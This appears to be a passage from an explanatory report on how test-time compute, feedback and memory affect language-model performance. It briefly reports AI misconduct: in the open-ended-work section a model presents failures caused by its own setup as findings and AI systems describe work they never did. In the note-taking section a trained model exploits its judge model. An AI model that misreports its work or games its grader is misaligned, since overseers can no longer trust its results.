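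When a model doubts right answers too often, more reasoning can make it less accurate, an effect called inverse scaling. For example, the earlier review fixes 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Starting from 80%, accuracy falls to 78% after one review and 76.3% after two, and if the rates stay the same, it approaches f/(f + h), or 66.7%. Starting from 50%, it would rise towards the same limit. Extra checking could therefore help a model on problems it finds hard and hurt it on problems it finds easy. Qu and colleagues found that extra episodes sometimes reduced accuracy in their longest chains, which is consistent with this, though those problems were hard ones.

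More reasoning seems to help only when the model's judgement is good enough. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five models forecast how well research ideas would work on eight small machine-learning tasks. Additional reasoning improved only the strongest models' forecasts. Forecasts from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in results, while those from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 explained very little.

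Needless rechecking of easy problems has become rarer. Researchers retested 50 published quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* (2026), models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics about a month and a half after the problem was first described. Developers could fix it easily because a wasteful answer to "2 + 3" is simple to detect and penalize.

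### Judging open-ended work

Most real work has no answer key, and current models check such work much less well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees.

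In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra had detected that something was unusual but didn't check whether its own setup was the cause. It could have done so by looking at whether the failed runs had hit the limit, or by repeating a few of them with a higher one.

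In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and again none met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Weak self-checking was among the most common faults in the Carnegie Mellon papers. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the check for scientific integrity, most often because the systems described work they had not done. Some papers contained figures that contradicted the systems' own logs, which the systems could have caught by comparing the two. Spending more time did not clearly help. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and did poorly, while Astra's median was 1.3 hours. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that working longer leads to worse results.

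Training probably explains part of the contrast with mathematics. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model a lot of practice in finding mistakes that change the answer, but much less in judging whether a chart is cluttered or a surprising result comes from a badly designed experiment.

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. The retest of 50 quirks found that newer models favour their own writing more than older ones did. But in the forecasting study, once the researchers allowed for each model's general optimism, the five models were no more optimistic about their own research ideas than the other models were. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.08. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since forecasting a measurable result leaves less room for taste than comparing two pieces of writing. The forecasting study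 compared the models only with each other, so it would have missed a bias all five shared, such as a preference for the kind of idea language models tend to produce.

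## How agents learn from feedback during a run

An agent is a model that can act and read the results. It can run programs, open web pages or make moves in a game, which gives it outside information that a model can't get by only rereading its own work. Byrnes's early complaint that in-context learners gain too little from results applies most directly to agents.

### One turn of the loop

Software called a harness connects the model to its surroundings. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that crashes on empty files:

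1. **Act.** The model writes a command to run the program's tests, and the harness executes it.
2. **Read the result.** The harness adds the output to the context, for example a division by zero at line 40.
3. **Record it.** The command and its output stay in the context, along with anything the model writes about them, such as "the average divides by the number of rows".
4. **Choose the next act.** The model reads all of this and edits line 40.

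The weights stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns about this program has to be in its context.

Repetition alone can look like learning. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on every attempt and learns nothing, it still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To demonstrate learning, an evaluation has to show that later attempts are better than earlier ones, or that the agent needs fewer attempts than chance would predict.

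### Scores in the context

In-context reinforcement learning means that a model improves over repeated attempts with its earlier attempts and their rewards in its context. The model produces these examples itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, whereas in ordinary in-context learning somebody else supplies them.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple way for a model to learn from feedback. After each attempt, they stored the model's answer with a number labelled "Reward". The next prompt contained the task and as many stored attempts as would fit. In one variant, they alternated between asking for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and asking for the best answer the model could build from those with the highest rewards. The tasks included creative writing, competition mathematics, a simulated science laboratory called ScienceWorld,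 and the Game of 24, which is similar to *Countdown* but has four numbers and a fixed target.

Song and colleagues found that a language model's answers improved as its attempts accumulated, even when the model scored its own work. Performance dropped when they removed the rewards or shortened the history. They concluded that reinforcement learning emerges while a language model is in use, with no change to its weights.

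If that is right, false rewards should do serious damage. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* with Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and saw up to ten of its earlier attempts each time. A program's score was the share of tests it passed. Depending on the run, the model saw true scores, random scores, no scores, or flipped scores, so that a program that had passed 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 10%. In all four conditions, the model did clearly better than when it saw no earlier attempts. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones. Replacing the true scores with random ones, or removing them, made almost no difference.

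The researchers then gave six models five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems, for a total of 360 pairs of a model and a problem:

- In 213 pairs, the earlier attempts with their true scores did not improve the model's results.
- In 133, they did, but random or flipped scores worked at least as well as true ones.
- In 14, they helped, and true scores worked best.

The count of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the three kinds of score differed only by chance and never tied, true scores would come first in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. So low a count probably means there were many ties, for example on problems that a model solved every time whatever scores it was given, and such problems can't be used to tell whether scores matter.

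A third experiment measured copying. Putting the worst of ten attempts in Qwen's context raised the log-probability of writing the same program again by 0.416 per token, which multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.5. Labelling this attempt as the best one added 0.058 (another 6%), about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

That comparison uses the worst attempt, and the results are more mixed for the programs the model actually wrote. Without any earlier attempts in its context, Qwen reproduced the best attempt 1.1% of the time. Showing the attempts without scores raised this to 1.8%, and adding the true scores raised it to 3.0%, so the scores had a larger effect than the attempts alone. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate to 13.2%, a much larger effect than any score had. Labelling every attempt a failure reduced the share of new programs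 that matched some earlier attempt only from 30.5% to about 27%, compared with 16.3% when the model saw no earlier attempts.

The old attempts seem to have worked mainly as templates. The average score on one programming benchmark was 0.245 with the original attempts, and it barely changed when their lines were scrambled (0.243) or when an inserted random token stopped them from running (0.242). Replacing them with attempts at a different problem halved the score to 0.122.

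These results count against the claim that small models learn from scores the way a reinforcement learning algorithm does, but they provide less evidence about reasoning models. Kwon and colleagues tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters, and they gave the models raw records without any analysis of what had gone wrong. Their prompts asked only for code or a single action, and a response in ScienceWorld could be at most 32 tokens long, so Qwen had little room to work out why an attempt had failed. But more reasoning may not be enough. GPT-5-mini could reason before answering and improved on 39 of its 60 problems, but it responded to the true scores on only 2.

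An agent also learns little from a score alone. If a program passes 40% of its tests, the agent can tell that the program has a mistake but not where it is, which an error message often shows.

### Written reflection

In Reflexion, a method from 2023, a model that fails at a task writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. *MDForge*, a 2026 paper on agents that design molecular simulations, points out that such methods depend on feedback that is detailed and easy to obtain. Researchers usually test them on tasks where an attempt takes seconds or minutes.

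Reflection changes what a model does next. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with a summary of what was going wrong, Qwen's copying fell to about 12%, below the rate for a model with no history. Telling the model to try something different had left it at about 30%. The test measured copying, not success, so it doesn't show that the new programs were better.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, models did better with plain scores than with Reflexion. They argue that a model's criticism of its own work is limited by its knowledge of the task, so a mistaken diagnosis can mislead the model on every later attempt. Models are unreliable at checking open-ended work, so reflection probably helps most when the result points to the error.

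### Exploring before acting

An agent also has to take actions that give it new information. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this by letting agents explore three text-based worlds (a household, ScienceWorld, and a crafting game with hidden recipes) without a task. Each agent had up to 100 steps to find out as much as it could. Its coverage was the share of facts on a prepared list that it discovered, such as which rooms it could reach and which objects it could use.

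Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks made the agents explore less. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. This happens because an agent that trains in the same few worlds earns more reward by going straight for the goal than by looking around, and it keeps doing so in new worlds.

Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%, so extensive training doesn't necessarily cause this narrowness. When Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a summary of what Opus had found, its success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. A summary of Qwen's own exploration lowered it by 2.2 points, presumably because an incomplete description of an environment can be worse than none.

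The researchers also trained the agent to explore, replacing about one in six training attempts with free exploration rewarded by coverage. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was then 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone, and it rose to 79.5% when the agent explored before starting a task. The difference was larger in the failed attempts. In one comparison, the agent trained only on tasks repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the agent also trained on exploration repeated actions 24.9% of the time and recovered from 20.1% of its errors. Much of small agents' apparent inability to learn from feedback may therefore come from what their training rewarded.

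### Games without instructions

The most demanding public test of this kind of learning is a set of 135 small video games with no stated rules, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. AI models are told in the prompt that they are playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each introduces several mechanics and combines them in later levels. Most of the games are private.

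The test scores how much experience a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h/a)².

An agent that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first three can score at most 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for any length of time between them.

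ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on tests with 458 members of the public, who each had one try at a game. The human baseline was originally the second-best player on each level and is now the median player among those who completed the level. This baseline is still higher than the typical person's performance, because many people never finish. In one public game, only 2 of 12 players finished. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

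Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within eight months:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
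| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* also shows that this progress is uneven. Grok 4.7, released in September, scored 10%, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored under 6%.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Random play almost never completes a level beyond the easy first one, so to win in so few actions, Astra must have used the results of earlier actions to choose later ones instead of trying everything.

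Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where things were, what each control did and which steps came next. One entry gives the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote software for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finding program, added combat rules and patrol movements, and then wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Some of the self-reported entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* build such checks into the harness. One of them, Retrodict, has to show that a proposed rule accounts for all the moves so far before it makes another.

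Some of this skill may come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Practice on related games could teach a model which rules to expect and how to test them, much as meta-reinforcement learning trains a procedure for learning. But the rules of each private game aren't in the model's weights, so it still has to discover them from its own moves.

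The games are also tidier than most real work, since they respond the same way every time and each has a definite goal. Their feedback is much richer than the scores in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, because every move produces a picture of its consequences. Astra is also far more capable than a 9-billion-parameter model. The two results therefore don't conflict, but they leave open how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the feedback.

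### When the context fills

A long game can produce more text than the context can hold, so some of it must be removed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor play to what the official harness removed. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

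OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of the deletions, which means replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores used the same set-up for every company to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize has since begun to publish results for both set-ups.

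Astra's results show how much the choice matters:

| Reasoning effort | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its reasoning, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Thinking longer before each move helped Astra a lot when it had only its notes, perhaps because it had to reconstruct what they left out, but hardly at all when its earlier reasoning was available. Astra's notes were unusually precise, yet even at maximum effort it scored 36 points lower with only the notes than with its earlier reasoning. Byrnes's critics left open how much understanding a few lines of notes can preserve, and in these games the notes preserved a good deal but far from all of it.

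Developers can train a model to take better notes. *MEMENTO* (2026) does this with GRPO for tasks that span several contexts. Notes from earlier contexts that are no longer available receive the same advantage as the complete attempt, so a note that helps produce a correct answer much later becomes more likely. In early experiments, the model often exploited the language model that judged its answers, so the researchers began screening answers for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length.

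### Lessons for the next run

When a run ends, the agent loses any context it hasn't saved. Many agents keep a memory file of facts and lessons, which the harness adds to the context of later runs along with any mistakes it contains. This is still in-context learning, because the weights don't change.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how models respond when a good decision fails by chance. Each of 256 invented situations offered two tools for a recurring job, with a log of 180 to 365 earlier runs of each tool. One tool might have worked in 270 of 300 runs and the other in 180. One more failure would lower the first tool's success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%, so it would still be the obvious choice. A model read an account of a run in which the better tool had failed and wrote a lesson for the future. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool after seeing the full log,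 the news of the failure and the lesson.

Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. All the evidence in the lesson was already in the log, but the lesson presented a single accident as a rule. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

The average combines very different results from different models. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". Part of the average may also reflect reasonable caution. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent accidents, and in those the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. It was about 18 points in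 the other half, where a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken.

Better instructions reduced the problem. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge a decision by what was known beforehand, the rate fell to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also let them say nothing needed to change lowered it to 3.1%. The experiment used one lesson at a time, but a real memory file may hold hundreds, with later lessons based on earlier ones.

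### Changing the weights

Instead of saving text, a system can change the model's weights. In test-time training, it does this using material from the current task before answering, for example by taking a few steps of gradient descent on a puzzle's worked examples. This is no longer in-context learning, because the outer optimizer is updating the weights again.

Test-time training was a breakthrough on the earlier ARC tests, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first version in 2024. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won the competition on the harder second version with 24%, using test-time training and artificial practice puzzles on a 4-billion-parameter model. By November 2026, GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, scored 95.8% on the second version. That doesn't prove that learning in context had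 overtaken learning in the weights, because some of the learning that once took place during the test may have moved into training. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles. Gemini 3, for instance, used the test's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

When an agent works for months, new subjects keep coming up and old facts stop being true. In July 2026, researchers compared eight ways of coping with this, only some of which changed the model's weights. Methods that only revised the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks, which lends some support to Byrnes's case for changing the weights. Compressing the context saved computation but did little to improve a model's ability to learn new tasks.

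The methods that changed the weights also had problems. Distillation here means training a model to match the predictions it makes when it can also see worked examples or feedback. It built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Davidson and colleagues had seen a similar problem in models that learned an updated fact but kept confirming the old one. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it.

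## How much performance extra test-time compute buys

A developer can use extra test-time compute by letting a model work longer on one attempt, or by having it make many separate attempts and keeping the best. Separate attempts are easier to analyse because none of them affects the others.

### Sampling many answers

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. All n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds, called coverage or pass@n, is

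1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, coverage is about 63%. Ten attempts would give 1%, and 3,000 would give 95%.

The gain from extra attempts depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which differs from problem to problem. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open mathematics problems when it gets one attempt at each. If p were 0.004 for every problem, 1,000 attempts at each would solve 98% of them. If 0.4% of the problems are easy for the model and p is practically zero for the rest, 1,000 attempts would still solve only about 0.4%. Rybin thinks the second case is closer to the truth.

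A second formula gives the most that selection can change a model's output. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rank all possible answers on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n attempts then has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected answers gives

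log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound if some do. For n = 1,000, it comes to 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A checker that only passes or fails answers creates many ties, so it moves the distribution less. For example, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 63% takes only 3.7 nats, or 5.4 bits.

Doubling the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about one bit, and going from 1,000 to a million adds about ten. The growth is only logarithmic because each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so finding an answer that is half as likely takes twice as many draws.

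High coverage also helps only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. Without a checker, it is common to take the most frequent answer. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown notes in his 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, that this raised the accuracy of Minerva, an early mathematical model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on the MATH problems. Voting stops improving accuracy before 100 samples, because by then the vote has settled on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right.

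### What one long run adds

Within a single run, later steps can use earlier results, so the chance of success can rise along the way. In the 20-step problem described earlier, checking each step reliably reduced the number of tries from 10²⁰ to about 200. Choosing the best of 200 complete attempts provides at most about 6 bits of selection, but a correct solution to that problem needs about 66.

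A long run can also go wrong in ways that fresh attempts avoid, for instance by building on a mistake, so we have to measure whether longer reasoning beats repeated sampling. Rybin compared an OpenAI plot of success against reasoning tokens with the curve expected from repeated sampling, and longer reasoning did better.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its harness lets a model write proofs in the language Lean, which checks every edit. When a proof fails the final check, the model summarizes its progress and failed approaches, then continues. On five problems, one long attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Three separate attempts cost $202 to reach the same rate. With still larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success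 rates than one long attempt.

All the systems in the comparison had solved these five problems at least once, which favours both strategies. On a sixth problem, all 16 attempts ended because Lean timed out.

Moalla and colleagues also varied how often the model compacted its context into a summary. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 of 100 undergraduate competition problems when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized after ten turns and 60 after 200. A detailed record of recent work helped a great deal until it became too long to use well.

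More thinking can even save money. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 problems at $20.63 each. At high effort it solved 99 at $5.34 each, because it submitted far fewer faulty proofs to Lean.

### Seven benchmarks, one method

The broadest measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Claude Opus and GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also included earlier AISI results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks.

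Each model had up to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and its context was compacted whenever it grew past 130,000 tokens. It could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

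The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. The last two columns compare a single run at the largest budget with ten runs that share the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
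| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

HealthBench awards partial credit. For the last two columns, McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above the median as a success.

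The gains on the two programming benchmarks look small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this and related work, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Some of the improvement therefore came from the feedback, which lets a model rule out a wrong answer and try another. A person asking a real question usually can't provide that feedback.

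At the largest budgets, ten short runs beat one long run on every benchmark, but they overtook it only at 9 to 10 million total tokens on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below those totals, it was better to put all the tokens into one run. An attempt at a hard mathematics or programming problem has to get far enough before it is worth starting another. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the model has no tools or environment to work in, ten runs were already better from about 219,000 tokens.

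Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, but the test included only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a single problem can shift the scores a lot.

### Success and the logarithm of tokens

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

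If each doubling of tokens adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (about 4.3 doublings) adds about 22 points, and the next 22 would take a billion tokens. Charts of such results usually put tokens on a logarithmic scale, which makes it look as if each gain takes the same number of extra tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warned in January 2025 that many people were misreading the results of OpenAI's o1 and o3 for this kind of reason. At 50 million tokens, the average AISI run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which is still modest compared with the cost of skilled labour.

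A logarithmic curve doesn't show how the model used the tokens, because independent guessing can also produce one if some tasks need ten guesses, others 100 and others 1,000. AISI's explanation is that tasks differ in how much work they require, so each larger budget lets the model solve another group of them. At equal cost, one long run beat ten short ones over most of the range on mathematics and programming, which is better evidence that long runs involve more than repeated guessing.

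AISI defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one somewhat weaker model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster from one release to the next when AISI measured it with a budget of 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million. Tests with a small fixed budget therefore understate both what current models can do and how quickly they are improving.

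McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models' advantage came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably, and less consistently from using fewer tokens. But the newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Human hours and tokens

AISI also compared the time a person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The data covered 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR. The relationship followed a power law,

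tokens ∝ (human time)^β,

with β between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If β is 0.7, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens. If β is 1.0, it needs ten times as many.

AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and week-long work billions. These figures rise faster than the formula predicts, so they are best treated as loose orders of magnitude. Even with β = 1, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a 40-hour week only 40 times as many as an hour. The fit also leaves out every task that no model solved, and some of those might need far more tokens than their length suggests.

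The power law implies that the 20-fold increase in budget should have been enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. So running out of tokens was probably only one reason models failed on long tasks, along with mistakes they never noticed and approaches that didn't work.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. If the spacing shrinks to ⅕, it has 12 points at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5² puts some diagonal points at that distance too. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

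OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. No outside program steered it through different proof strategies, so any search took place in the model's own reasoning.

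*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof, and quotes a passage from the chain of thought that shows the key idea forming. The model wrote that the best arrangements might involve enormously complex algebraic numbers, and that this could be a source of counterexamples. It concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Number fields are systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions. The finished construction uses them to build a grid in many dimensions, then projects it onto the plane.

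Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians who wrote *Remarks*, suggests a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could reconstruct it in time t after receiving a hint of k bits. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so the difficulty is something like

2ᵏ + t.

"Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though Gowers thinks it should count for more here because nearly everyone expected the conjecture to be true. He guesses that the whole sequence of hints for this proof would be fairly short. His measure also applies to repeated sampling, since a thousand attempts can replace about ten bits of hint. They can't replace t, the long calculation that follows the right idea, because each attempt has to do that calculation in full.

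Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that, after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint. This suggests that GPT-5.5 could manage the calculation and mainly lacked the idea of where to start.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians, had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. He told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that AI systems can pursue unpromising approaches for longer than mathematicians do. Extra compute is especially useful on a problem like this, where the approach is long and looks unpromising but each step uses known mathematics.

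Once the proof had passed its checks, OpenAI tested how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. By Understanding AI's reading of the resulting chart, the model succeeded about half of the time even with the largest token budget. That is a very high rate for an 80-year-old conjecture. Seven independent attempts at 50% each would give about a 99% chance of at least one success. Longer reasoning and repetition work well together here because longer reasoning raises each attempt's chance of success enough that a few attempts suffice.

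The 50% figure can't be applied to other open problems, because OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and ran this test on one the model had already solved. Understanding AI adds that OpenAI could have run the model on that problem many times before it first succeeded.

Rybin estimated the cost from OpenAI's published summary of the chain of thought, which runs to about 120 pages. If the original was 20 times as long, it contained at most 1 to 2 million tokens, which would cost no more than about $100 to generate. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate excludes any failed attempts. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the successful run cost less than a mathematician earns in a month.

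A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got part of the way to OpenAI's solution with the help of a harness that carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the system, run after the announcement and without internet access, arrived at the solution's central architecture over 15 rounds. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false when they chose it, but the case still illustrates how saved results can make up for some of what a model can't do in one run.

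### Runs that last for days

Brown's slides show how quickly runs have lengthened. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes. The model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and current harnesses keep models working for days or weeks. Because a chain of thought is sequential, waiting time eventually becomes a limit. Parallel attempts finish sooner but, as Brown notes, use compute less efficiently.

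According to The Quantum Insider, the system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run using a non-public Anthropic model. At 50 tokens a second, which Rybin gives as a typical speed, a single chain of thought would reach between 9 and 13 million tokens by then. That is far more than fits into one context, so the system must have saved and reused intermediate results, divided the work among several models, or both. Little can therefore be inferred about the total compute from the number of days, since it could be many times what a single chain would use.

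Long runs can also be productive on less famous problems. Moalla and colleagues gave their harness 236 open problems, and it settled 8. One of the proofs it produced took 95 hours of active work, and another was 7,124 lines long.

A large budget doesn't guarantee success, though. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and an early version of GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The 340 attempts produced two solutions. Astra may have been slightly handicapped because its budget display used the wrong prices and showed about $140 left when the budget had run out. Several results from October and November were on much harder problems, so the low September score reflects the models and budget tested more than any lasting limit.

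### Where extra reasoning buys little

Extra test-time compute barely raised HealthBench scores in AISI's tests. All six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget more than 600-fold added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code. A model giving medical advice has no comparable test. In many runs, the model reached a good answer and then made it worse.

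The jump from 50.1% to 78.4% with ten short runs depends on the grader picking the best of ten attempts, so it doesn't clearly contradict this. A patient or doctor using the model would have to know which answer was best. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat curve may have other causes, such as missing medical knowledge or a grader that can't distinguish good answers from very good ones.

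Security work shows a similar contrast. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more spending raised success on Cybench, which consists of offensive exercises where an agent finds out immediately whether it has succeeded. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive incident investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than several of its rivals. The BOTS result compares different models, so each might still gain from a larger budget.

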